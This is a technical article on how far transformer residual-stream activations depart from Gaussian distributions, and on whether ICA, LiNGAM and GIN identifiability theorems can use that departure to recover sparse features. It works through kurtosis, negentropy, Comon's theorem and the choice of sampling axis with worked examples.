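# How non-Gaussian transformer activations are, and whether identifiability theorems can use it

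## Activations, directions and the Gaussian benchmark

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The usual first approximation to the distribution of activations over a large sample of text is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. This approximation fails because a few entries of the vector are far larger than the rest, a few tokens have enormous values, and some combinations of entries stay near zero except on rare kinds of text.

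Engineers care about these departures because very large values make it harder to compress activations by storing them at low numerical precision, which is called quantization. Researchers who want to know which variables a network computes care because certain theorems show that hidden variables, or sources, can be recovered from mixtures of them if the sources are statistically independent and not Gaussian. This property is called identifiability, and it means that the data determine the sources, up to trivial changes such as their order. The methods based on these theorems are known as independent component analysis (ICA). Whether ICA can recover a network's variables from its non-Gaussian activations depends on where the non-Gaussianity comes from.

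### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer first converts each token to an embedding, a vector stored for that entry in its vocabulary. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

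A toy residual stream with four entries is enough to show the vocabulary. Let

$$x = (1,\,-2,\,1,\,8).$$

Each entry of $x$ is a coordinate, so the fourth coordinate is 8. A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1, and the projection of $x$ onto $u$ is the inner product $u \cdot x = \sum_i u_i x_i$. For $u = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the projection is $(1 - 2 + 1 + 8)/2 = 4$. Each coordinate is also a projection, and the fourth is the projection onto $(0,0,0,1)$.

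We can also describe the same $x$ by its projections onto four other perpendicular directions. One is the $u$ above, and the other three also have entries of $\pm\tfrac12$, with the sign patterns $(+,-,+,-)$, $(+,+,-,-)$ and $(+,-,-,+)$. The four projections are 4, −2, −5 and 5. The vector's length is still $\sqrt{70}$, and the old coordinates can be computed from the new ones, so the rotation loses no information. But the largest absolute value has fallen from 8 to 5, so how extreme an activation looks depends on the directions along which we measure it.

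In principle, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes back through another, so rotating the stream and adjusting all these matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. (This sets aside layer normalization, a rescaling step before each block, which can depend slightly on the choice of coordinates.) Interpretability researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) notes that if a model represents something along an arbitrary direction in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate should receive about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude, which is 1/64 when $d$ = 4,096. Large values in only a handful of coordinates are therefore a puzzle, since something must have singled those coordinates out.

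### Measuring the distance from a Gaussian

Suppose that someone has recorded one projection over many tokens and has a long list of numbers. (One can also take the list from the coordinates of a single token, which answers a different question.) Treat them as draws of a random variable $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The most common measure of non-Gaussianity is the excess kurtosis,

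$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3 .$$

Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian an excess kurtosis of 0. Many papers skip the subtraction, so a Gaussian has a value of 3 in their results. A uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 has variance 1/3 and fourth moment 1/5, so its excess kurtosis is $(1/5)/(1/9) - 3 = -1.2$. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, has variance 2 and fourth moment 24 in its standard form, so its excess kurtosis is $24/4 - 3 = 3$. The lowest possible value is −2, for a fair coin flip between two values, and there is no upper limit.

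Kurtosis raises each standardized deviation to the fourth power, so it depends mostly on observations far from the mean and very little on those within one standard deviation. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, rejected the old textbook reading of kurtosis as the sharpness of the peak and argued that its only unambiguous meaning is the extremity of the tails. In practice, a single unusual token can make the sample kurtosis very large. If 9,999 of 10,000 recorded values are equal and one differs, the sample excess kurtosis is about 9,995, whatever the size of the difference.

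A variable can also be non-Gaussian and have zero excess kurtosis. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and $+\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each has variance 1 and fourth moment $9 \times \tfrac13 = 3$. Its excess kurtosis is therefore exactly 0, even though it takes only three values and is clearly not Gaussian. Forré (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that identifiability requires non-normal sources, which is a weaker condition than non-zero excess kurtosis, so measuring zero does not rule out ICA.

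Skewness, $\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^3]/\sigma^3$, measures asymmetry and is positive when the long tail is on the right. It is 0 for every symmetric distribution with a finite third moment, including both the Gaussian and the three-valued distribution, so it cannot distinguish between those two.

Negentropy is the more principled measure. Entropy here means $H(X) = -\mathbb{E}[\log f(X)]$, where $f$ is the probability density, and negentropy is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance (for a vector, the same covariance matrix) minus the entropy of $X$. Since the Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, negentropy is never negative, and it is 0 only for a Gaussian. The trouble is that one needs the density to compute it. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) describes the usual way around this, which is to pick an even function that does not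 grow too fast and compare its average over the data with its average under a Gaussian. Another shortcut uses only skewness and excess kurtosis. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Oja (2020), in *Notion of information and independent component analysis*, give it as (skewness² + κ²/4)/12, valid in the neighborhood of a Gaussian. Away from that neighborhood it can mislead, as simple arithmetic on the distributions above shows:

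| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Negentropy (nats) | Shortcut from skewness and kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.176 | 0.030 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.072 | 0.188 |

The Laplace distribution is farther from a Gaussian than the uniform distribution is when measured by kurtosis, but closer when measured by negentropy. The shortcut gives the same ordering as kurtosis, and *Independent vector analysis* (2025) criticizes it for being sensitive to outliers, as kurtosis is. A figure for non-Gaussianity therefore means little unless the measure is named.

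The negentropy of a whole vector stays the same under any invertible linear map, including a rotation. So the change of directions that turned 8 into 5 can make individual coordinates look more Gaussian over a sample of tokens, but it cannot bring the joint distribution any closer to a Gaussian.

### Why the Gaussian is the natural benchmark

The residual stream is a sum, and sums of many small random contributions tend to be Gaussian. This is the central limit theorem. In the version that fits best here, the contributions $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent and have finite variances, but they need not have the same distribution. Write $s_n^2$ for the variance of their sum. The sum, centered and divided by $s_n$, approaches a standard Gaussian as $n$ grows if for every $\varepsilon > 0$

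$$\frac{1}{s_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)^2\,;\; |X_i-\mu_i| > \varepsilon s_n\right] \to 0 ,$$

where the expectation counts only the cases in which the inequality after the semicolon holds. This is Lindeberg's condition. In words: swings that are large compared with the spread of the total must account for a vanishing share of the variance. It follows that no single contribution may dominate.

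Kurtosis makes the condition concrete. If a contribution has excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$ and supplies a share $w_i$ of the variance of an independent sum, then the excess kurtosis of the sum is

$$\kappa = \sum_i w_i^2\, \kappa_i .$$

The sum of a thousand independent Laplace contributions with equal variance has an excess kurtosis of $3/1000 = 0.003$, which is too small to distinguish from a Gaussian's zero in a modest sample. If one of them supplies half the variance and the others split the rest equally, the excess kurtosis rises to about 0.75.

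The sum can also be far from Gaussian when no single contribution dominates. Suppose that each of the thousand contributions is an on/off variable that is on for one token in a thousand. Each has an excess kurtosis of about 995, and their sum, again with equal shares of the variance, has an excess kurtosis of about 1. The sum is clearly not Gaussian because only about one contribution is on for a typical token. How close it is to Gaussian depends on how many contributions are on at the same time. With a hundred thousand contributions, about a hundred are on per token, and the excess kurtosis falls to 0.01.

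Independence is the less plausible assumption, because later blocks compute their outputs nonlinearly from the accumulated sum of earlier ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against inferring too much from the additive form, since changing an early term changes all the later terms in ways that no simple formula predicts. Some versions of the central limit theorem allow weak dependence, but we can't assume that the dependence inside a transformer is weak. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect roughly Gaussian activations, but it doesn't guarantee them.

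Another reason the Gaussian is a convenient benchmark is that every projection of a jointly Gaussian vector is Gaussian. The converse also holds, because the distributions of all the projections determine the distribution of the vector (the Cramér–Wold device, which Forré proves). One clearly non-Gaussian direction therefore rules out joint Gaussianity, even if the histogram of every coordinate is bell-shaped.

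### Sparse features and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research supplies a candidate for the non-Gaussian contributions. A sparse feature is a property of the text that the model represents by a direction and that is active on only a small share of tokens. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write an activation vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

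where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is on that token. The sum may have many more features than $x$ has coordinates, an arrangement called superposition, which can work because few features are active at once. To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. Its encoder computes the $f_i$ by a linear map followed by a step that sets negative values to zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them by the formula above. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this to the inside of an MLP block, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) covers the residual stream as well. One feature in *Towards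 Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

An on/off variable as rare as Arabic script in that data has an excess kurtosis of about 764. The value measured in the residual stream can be much lower, because a projection onto the feature's direction also picks up everything else that overlaps with that direction. If the rest is Gaussian and independent of the feature, and the feature supplies 1% of the variance, the formula for sums gives an excess kurtosis of $0.01^2 \times 764$, or about 0.08, so the projection looks almost Gaussian even though the feature is sparse. At 10% of the variance, the excess kurtosis is about 7.6.

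Sparsity also does not imply independence. The SAE's training objective has no term that rewards independent features, and other features in the same dictionary as the Arabic feature also fire on Arabic script. When the model splits a character into two tokens, the Arabic feature fires only on the second, while one of these other features fires on the first. Knowing that one of them is active reveals a lot about the others.

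Heavy tails can arise even when there are no independent sources to recover. One example is a vector of independent standard Gaussian entries, all multiplied by the same random factor, which is 1 on half of the tokens and 2 on the other half. The projection onto any direction then has an excess kurtosis of 1.08. But no linear change of coordinates makes the components independent, because they share the factor, so a very large value in one makes large values in the others more likely. An analyst who looked only at kurtosis might well apply ICA, even though there are no independent components to recover.

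We should ask how far a set of activations departs from the Gaussian benchmark and whether the departures come from independent sources.

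## What independence-based identifiability theorems assume

ICA starts from an explicit model of how hidden sources produce the data. An observed vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates is

$$x = As ,$$

where the vector $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ holds the values of the sources and the mixing matrix $A$ is the same for every observation. Column $j$ of $A$ is the direction in which source $j$ moves $x$. The formula for sparse features has almost the same form, with the feature activities $f_i$ as sources and the directions $d_i$ as columns. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, set out the basic version, in which the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, $A$ is square and invertible, and there is no separate noise term.

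They also fix the mean of each source at 0 and its variance at 1. This loses no generality, because doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves $x$ unchanged. For the same reason, no method can recover the scale or sign of a source, or the order of the sources. $A$ is identifiable if any two mixing matrices that give the same distribution of $x$ differ only in these ways. Identifiability is a property of the model, so if it fails, neither a better algorithm nor more data will help.

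### Whitening and the missing rotation

The covariance matrix of $x$ supplies part of the answer. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it equals

$$C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = AA^\top .$$

Whitening multiplies $x$ by $C^{-1/2}$, which gives $z = C^{-1/2}x = Qs$ with $Q = C^{-1/2}A$. The components of $z$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Because $QQ^\top = C^{-1/2}AA^\top C^{-1/2} = I$, the matrix $Q$ is orthogonal, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. In two dimensions, $A$ has four unknown entries and the covariance matrix gives three equations, so one angle remains unknown.

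If both sources are Gaussian, nothing in the data can supply that angle. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. So $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ are again two independent standard Gaussians, and an analyst has no grounds for preferring the original pair to this one, or to the pair at any other angle.

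With two fair coin flips in place of the Gaussians, each taking values −1 and +1, the pair $(s_1, s_2)$ sits on the four corners of a square. A 45-degree rotation moves these corners to $(\pm\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt2)$. The new components are still uncorrelated with variance 1, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is 0, the other is not. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the components independent, and those just swap the coins or flip their signs.

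The same difference appears in the kurtosis. By the earlier formula for sums, projecting two independent sources at angle $\theta$ gives an excess kurtosis of $\kappa_1\cos^4\theta + \kappa_2\sin^4\theta$. For the coins this is −2 at 0 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees, and for two Laplace sources it falls from 3 to 1.5. Many ICA algorithms therefore look for the directions with the most non-Gaussian projections. This search always returns some directions, even when the data contain no independent sources. If the data are spherically symmetric but not Gaussian, these directions are arbitrary.

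For $n$ sources with smooth densities, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the components of $z = Qs$ are also independent. The log density of $z$ is then a sum of functions of one component each, so its Hessian is diagonal. This Hessian equals $QDQ^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries $d_i = (\log p_i)''(s_i)$ and $p_i$ is the density of source $i$. For a standard Gaussian source, $d_i$ is −1 everywhere, so if all sources are Gaussian, $D = -I$ and every rotation $Q$ satisfies the condition. If no source is Gaussian, each $d_i$ changes with $s_i$, so one can choose a point where all the $d_i$ differ. By the uniqueness of eigenvectors, $Q$ can then only reorder the sources and change their signs. The proof still works with one Gaussian source, because one can choose a point where the other $d_i$ differ from −1. With two Gaussian sources, two entries of $D$ are equal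 at every point, and the rotation between those two sources cannot be determined.

### The theorems of Darmois–Skitovich and Comon

Darmois and Skitovich proved a more general result in the 1950s, which needs no smooth densities. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, use it in the following form. Let $e_1, \dots, e_p$ be independent random variables, and let

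$$X_1 = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad X_2 = \sum_i \beta_i e_i .$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, then every $e_j$ for which $\alpha_j\beta_j \neq 0$ is Gaussian. Two sums that share a non-Gaussian $e_j$ are therefore dependent, even when their weights make them uncorrelated.

Comon's 1994 theorem turns this into a guarantee for ICA. It assumes that $x = As$ with $A$ invertible, and that the sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are mutually independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. If some matrix $M$ then makes the components of $Mx$ mutually independent, those components are the sources, up to order and scale. Invertibility means that there are as many sources as dimensions. If there are fewer sources and the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, the data lie in a smaller subspace, and the theorem applies inside it.

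To prove this, write $Mx = Ws$, where $W = MA$ is invertible. If column $j$ of $W$ has two nonzero entries, then source $j$ contributes to two independent outputs, so it is Gaussian by Darmois–Skitovich. At most one source is Gaussian, so at most one column can have more than one nonzero entry. Each of the other columns has a single nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different rows because $W$ is invertible. This leaves only one row over, so if the Gaussian source appeared in two outputs, one of them would contain only that source and the other would be correlated with it. This contradicts independence, so every column has exactly one nonzero entry.

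*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem for a trained image network, where $x$ is the network's embedding and $s$ is the properties that generated the image. It also gives a theorem for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated projections. PCA does not require non-Gaussian sources. It recovers uncorrelated sources if their variances all differ and the network stores them in perpendicular directions. Superposition violates the second condition because it stores more than $n$ sources in $n$ dimensions, which have room for only $n$ perpendicular directions.

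The more damaging problem, which Leemann and colleagues also raise, is that real concepts often occur together. Most of the pictures of jack-o'-lanterns in their example have dark backgrounds, so "jack-o'-lantern" and "darkness" are not independent, and neither theorem covers them. The Arabic-script features of the previous section are an example from text. The theorems don't apply even if the network represents both properties well, each along its own direction, because the dependence is in the data.

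Linearity matters just as much. Darmois showed in 1952 that an invertible nonlinear transformation can make components independent without recovering the true sources. For any two continuous variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $g$ be the probability that the second variable is below its observed value, given the observed value of the first. Whatever $x_1$ is, $g$ has a uniform distribution, so $g$ is independent of $x_1$. The same construction works after any initial transformation of the data, so almost any variable can pass as an independent component, however non-Gaussian the true sources are. For a transformer, linearity is required only in the last step, from the sources to the activations. The network can compute the sources from the text nonlinearly.

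These theorems also assume the exact distribution is known, but in practice we have only a finite sample. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied sources that are Gaussian except for a small contamination that shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows. Their results suggest that if the contamination shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ or faster, the data determine only $AA^\top$, where $A$ is the mixing matrix. This product is the covariance matrix, so the non-Gaussianity doesn't help identify $A$. Sources can therefore satisfy the conditions of Comon's theorem and still be too close to Gaussian for the available tokens to determine $A$.

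### More sources than dimensions

Superposition violates the premise that there are no more sources than dimensions. ICA researchers call a model with more sources than dimensions overcomplete. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, give separate conditions for three properties: whether the data determine the mixing matrix (identifiability), whether a linear map can recover the sources (separability), and whether the data determine the distributions of the sources (uniqueness).

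Separability fails in the overcomplete case. Suppose that $x_1 = s_1 + s_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 + s_3$. The source values $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ both give $x = (1, 1)$, so knowing $A$ exactly is not enough to recover the sources. An SAE would return $(0, 0, 1)$ because its training penalizes total activity. This relies on the added assumption that the sources are sparse, which does not follow from independence.

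If no source is Gaussian and no two columns of $A$ are proportional, the distribution of $x$ still determines the columns up to order and scale. This is most of what matters for finding feature directions, since the directions are the columns.

A Gaussian source does more damage here than in Comon's setting. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the familiar allowance of one Gaussian source applies only when there are no more sources than observed variables, and they give an exact condition for the overcomplete case. A small example shows how the allowance fails. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent and non-Gaussian, and let

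$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(u + g_1) + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(v + g_2) + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} g_3 ,$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are independent Gaussians with variances 4, 1 and 1. Only one of the three sources, $g_3$, is Gaussian. Taken together, the Gaussian parts have variances 5 and 2 and covariance 1. Now change the variance of $g_1$ to 1 and that of $g_2$ to 1.75, and let $g_3$ act along $(2, \tfrac12)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. The Gaussian parts again have variances 5 and 2 and covariance 1, so $x$ has the same distribution as before, and the direction of $g_3$ is not identifiable.

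Measurement noise causes the same problem. If each of $n$ coordinates has its own noise in addition to $n$ sources, the $n$ observations depend on $2n$ independent terms. SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so anyone who treats SAE features as sources has to specify what the remainder is. If the remainder is Gaussian, it counts toward the limit on Gaussian sources.

When all the sources are non-Gaussian, identifiability sets no upper limit on the number of directions that can be found, but particular algorithms do. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes a method that recovers the matrices $d_i d_i^\top$ built from the columns $d_i$. The method needs these matrices to be linearly independent, which caps the number of sources at $p(p+1)/2$ in $p$ dimensions, or about 8.4 million for $p$ = 4,096. The number of features is therefore a smaller obstacle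 than their dependence on one another.

### LiNGAM: independence in the noise terms

Some theorems allow the variables of interest to depend on each other and ask for independence elsewhere. The best-known model of this kind is the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. Each observed variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a noise term of its own:

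$$x_i = \sum_j b_{ij}x_j + e_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = Bx + e .$$

The noise terms $e_i$ must be mutually independent and non-Gaussian, and the causal graph must be acyclic, meaning that no variable indirectly causes itself. Solving for $x$ gives $x = (I-B)^{-1}e$. This is the ICA model with the noise terms as sources and $A = (I-B)^{-1}$, so ICA recovers the noise terms, but in an unknown order. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, acyclicity then fixes the order. With two variables, $A^{-1} = I - B$ has ones on its diagonal and a single zero elsewhere. If the two noise terms come out in the wrong order, the zero lands on the diagonal, where both entries must be ones.

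Ordinary regression can also reveal the direction of cause and effect when the noise is non-Gaussian. Let $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = x_1 + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with variance 1. Regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$ leaves the residual $e_2$, which is independent of $x_1$. Regressing $x_1$ on $x_2$ leaves $\tfrac12(e_1 - e_2)$, which is uncorrelated with $x_2 = e_1 + e_2$ but, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, dependent on it unless $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both Gaussian. In the Gaussian case, the residual is independent of the regressor in both directions, so the regressions don't reveal which variable is the cause.

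All this assumes that there are no hidden common causes, since a hidden cause of two variables would make their noise terms dependent. That assumption fails for the coordinates of a residual stream at one layer. They are joint effects of the text and earlier computation and do not cause one another, so an analyst who sees only that layer cannot observe their common causes.

### The generalized independent noise condition

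Xie and colleagues designed the generalized independent noise (GIN) condition for models with hidden causes. Take two sets of observed variables and write them as vectors $Y$ and $Z$ with mean zero. The GIN condition holds for the ordered pair $(Z, Y)$ if a nonzero vector of weights $w$ with

$$w^\top \mathbb{E}[YZ^\top] = 0$$

also makes $w^\top Y$ statistically independent of $Z$. The equation makes the weighted sum uncorrelated with everything in $Z$, and one then has to test whether it is independent as well.

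The smallest useful case has one hidden cause $L$ and three observed variables,

$$x_1 = L + e_1, \qquad x_2 = 2L + e_2, \qquad x_3 = L + e_3,$$

where $L$ and the three noise terms are independent and have mean zero. Let $Y = (x_1, x_2)$ and $Z = x_3$. If $L$ has variance $v$, the covariance of $x_1$ with $x_3$ is $v$ and that of $x_2$ with $x_3$ is $2v$. The weights must satisfy $w_1 v + 2 w_2 v = 0$, so $w = (2, -1)$, up to scale. The weighted sum is

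$$2x_1 - x_2 = 2e_1 - e_2 .$$

The hidden cause $L$ cancels, and the remainder is independent of $x_3 = L + e_3$. GIN therefore holds, and checking it does not require observing or estimating $L$.

Now add another independent hidden cause, $M$, that acts on $x_2$ and $x_3$ only, so that $x_2 = 2L + M + e_2$ and $x_3 = L + M + e_3$. Let $L$ and $M$ have variance 1. The covariances with $x_3$ are now 1 and 3, which gives the weights $(3, -1)$ and the sum

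$$3x_1 - x_2 = L - M + 3e_1 - e_2 .$$

This sum is uncorrelated with $x_3$ because the contributions of $L$ and $M$ to the covariance cancel. But both hidden causes are still present in both the sum and $x_3$. If either cause is non-Gaussian, the sum and $x_3$ are dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, and GIN fails, as it should.

If every variable is Gaussian, GIN cannot fail in this way. Jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are independent, so once the weights satisfy the covariance equation, the independence test passes automatically, whether there is one hidden cause or two. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, prove this for linear Gaussian models in general. GIN then tests only whether suitable weights exist, which depends on the rank of a covariance matrix. With non-Gaussian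 data, GIN can also distinguish some causal graphs that imply the same ranks for all covariance matrices. Xie and colleagues give two such graphs over four observed variables, one of which has an arrow from $x_3$ to $x_4$. For one choice of $Y$ and $Z$, GIN fails in the graph with the arrow and holds in the other.

A passing GIN test is easy to misread, because the conditions that Xie and colleagues prove sufficient for GIN do not mention non-Gaussianity. They require $Y = AS + E_Y$ and $Z = BS + E_Z$, where $S$ is a vector of common causes, $A$ has linearly independent columns, $Y$ has more entries than $S$, $E_Y$ is independent of both $S$ and $E_Z$, and the covariances between $S$ and $Z$ have full rank. The causes in $S$ may depend on one another, which is an advance on Comon's premises. Non-Gaussianity is needed only to infer the hidden structure from a passing test. With nearly Gaussian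 activations, GIN would seem to hold almost everywhere, so a pass would be very weak evidence about that structure.

### Recovering hidden hierarchies

GIN can also show the direction of causation between hidden variables. Suppose that $M = L + \varepsilon$, where $L$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1, that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are noisy copies of $L$, and that $q_1$ and $q_2$ are noisy copies of $M$. Then $q_1 - p_1$ contains only $\varepsilon$ and noise, so it is independent of $p_2$. If we swap the roles of $L$ and $M$, the combination uncorrelated with $q_2$ is $q_1 - 2p_1$, which contains $\varepsilon - L$, while $q_2$ contains $\varepsilon + L$. GIN holds only in the first case, so $L$ causes $M$.

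The algorithm in the 2023 paper builds a whole hierarchy from such tests. It first looks for groups of observed variables that share hidden parents, and the size of the smallest group that passes gives the number of parents. It then replaces the children with their hidden parents and searches again, always testing observed descendants in place of the hidden variables. In an example with 13 observed and 9 hidden variables, the first round finds five hidden variables, the next finds three above those, and the last finds the one at the top. Further tests determine the causal order and remove unnecessary arrows.

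The guarantee requires all relations to be linear and acyclic, and every variable to have its own independent, non-Gaussian noise. No observed variable may cause a hidden one. Any reduced rank in the covariance matrices must result from the causal graph, not from coincidence (rank-faithfulness). Every hidden variable must also belong to some set of $p$ hidden variables with at least $2p$ "pure" children and at least one further neighbor in the graph. Pure children depend on the rest of the system, and on each other, only through that set. When $p = 1$, the hidden variable therefore needs at least two pure children and one more neighbor. The children may themselves be hidden, which allows a hierarchy. Even under these conditions, the causal order among hidden variables that share the same children remains unknown.

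*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes this combination of linear functions, non-Gaussian distributions and structural conditions as strong. The requirement for pure children looks especially hard to meet in a residual stream. If features point in arbitrary directions, every coordinate carries a little of every active feature, so few coordinates are pure children of any one feature. An analyst would have to choose other observed variables, such as projections onto chosen directions, and argue that they are pure.

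The evidence that the method works also comes from much smaller and much less Gaussian systems. The 2020 paper's simulations used 500 to 2,000 samples, at most a handful of hidden variables, and noise made by raising a uniform variable to the fifth power, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.8. The 2023 simulations used squared exponential variables, which have an excess kurtosis of about 85. Xie and colleagues warn that independence tests lose accuracy as $Z$ gets larger, and that higher-order statistics need many more samples than covariances do.

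### What to check in a set of activations

These premises concern the sources, or in causal models the noise terms, not whether the observed activations are non-Gaussian. Suppose 100 independent sources, one Laplace and 99 Gaussian, are mixed by a matrix with no zero entries. Every observed coordinate is then non-Gaussian, because by Cramér's theorem a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if all of them are. But the data determine only the mixing matrix's column for the Laplace source, and the other 99 sources can be rotated among themselves without changing the distribution of the data. Cramér's theorem makes exactly Gaussian data unlikely, and proponents of LiNGAM-type models cite it as a reason to expect non-Gaussian data everywhere, but the data can still be arbitrarily close to Gaussian.

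A measurement on activations can therefore support or undermine the following premises, which it helps to check one at a time.

1. The activations are a linear function of the sources, and the mixing matrix is the same for every token in the sample.
2. The sources are mutually independent. Whitening makes the components of any data uncorrelated, so a lack of correlation is no evidence for this.
3. At most one source is Gaussian. In the overcomplete case the safe requirement is that none is, and in LiNGAM and the GIN-based models every noise term must be non-Gaussian.
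4. There are no more sources than dimensions, and the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent. With more sources, one can at best recover their directions, and their values only with some further assumption such as sparsity.
5. Nothing is left over. Any noise beyond the listed sources counts as additional sources under premises 3 and 4.
6. The sources are far enough from Gaussian for the number of tokens in the sample.
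7. For LiNGAM, the causal relations are linear and acyclic, the noise terms are independent, and the analyst observes every common cause.
8. For hidden hierarchies, premise 7 holds for the observed and hidden variables taken together, except that common causes may be hidden. No observed variable causes a hidden one, each hidden variable has enough pure children and neighbors, and no covariance matrix has a reduced rank by coincidence.

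## Choosing what to sample: one token's coordinates or one direction over many tokens

Recorded activations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. An analyst can compute kurtosis along a row, down a column, or over all the entries at once, and papers call any of these the kurtosis of the activations. On the same data, the results can differ by more than 200. ICA depends on how activations vary from token to token, so the relevant kurtosis is that of a column, or of another direction, over many tokens.

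### Kurtosis over coordinates and over tokens

Let $x_{tj}$ be coordinate $j$ of token $t$'s vector, with $d$ coordinates and $T$ tokens. The kurtosis over coordinates, $K_t$, is the excess kurtosis of one token's entries $x_{t1}, \dots, x_{td}$. Researchers often average it over many tokens. Elhage and colleagues used it to study privileged bases. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses it to measure outliers at each layer and token position, and *MultiHaluDet* (2026) includes it among the statistics that help a classifier detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both papers report kurtosis without subtracting 3.

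The kurtosis over tokens, $K_u$, is the excess kurtosis of the $T$ projections $p_t = u \cdot x_t$ onto one direction $u$. If $u$ points along coordinate $j$, then $p_t = x_{tj}$, and $K_u$ is the excess kurtosis of column $j$.

The second quantity, measured along one direction over many tokens, is relevant to ICA because the model $x_t = As_t$ treats each token as one draw of the sources. Independence and non-Gaussianity describe how $s_t$ varies across tokens. Within one token, the sources are fixed, and the entries $x_{tj} = \sum_i A_{ji}s_{ti}$ differ only because the rows of $A$ differ. The kurtosis over coordinates therefore depends heavily on the mixing matrix and the basis. Rotating the residual stream changes this kurtosis without changing the sources.

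The kurtosis over coordinates, $K_t$, is useful for studying quantization. If all the entries of a token's vector share one quantization scale, a single huge entry makes the steps coarse for all the others, and $K_t$ is high for vectors with such an entry. $K_t$ can't exceed about $d - 5$, the value for a vector with one nonzero entry, so comparisons between models of different widths need to account for that limit.

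### A Gaussian with a pooled kurtosis of 247

Many surveys pool all the entries of the table into one histogram, which mixes variation between tokens with variation between coordinates. Suppose that the activations have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0, one with standard deviation 20 and the others with standard deviation 1. Over tokens, every coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 0, and so does every other direction. But the pooled entries have variance $(400 + 999)/1000 = 1.399$ and fourth moment $3(160{,}000 + 999)/1000 \approx 483$, which gives

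$$\frac{483}{1.399^2} \approx 247$$

on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3, or an excess kurtosis of about 244. The data are jointly Gaussian, so ICA can recover nothing from them. (PCA would find the large coordinate from its variance, but the directions of the other 999 would remain arbitrary.)

For jointly Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variances $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the same calculation gives

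$$\text{pooled excess kurtosis} = 3\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{mean}(v)^2},$$

where the mean and variance on the right are taken over the coordinates. A high pooled kurtosis can therefore mean only that some coordinates are larger than others.

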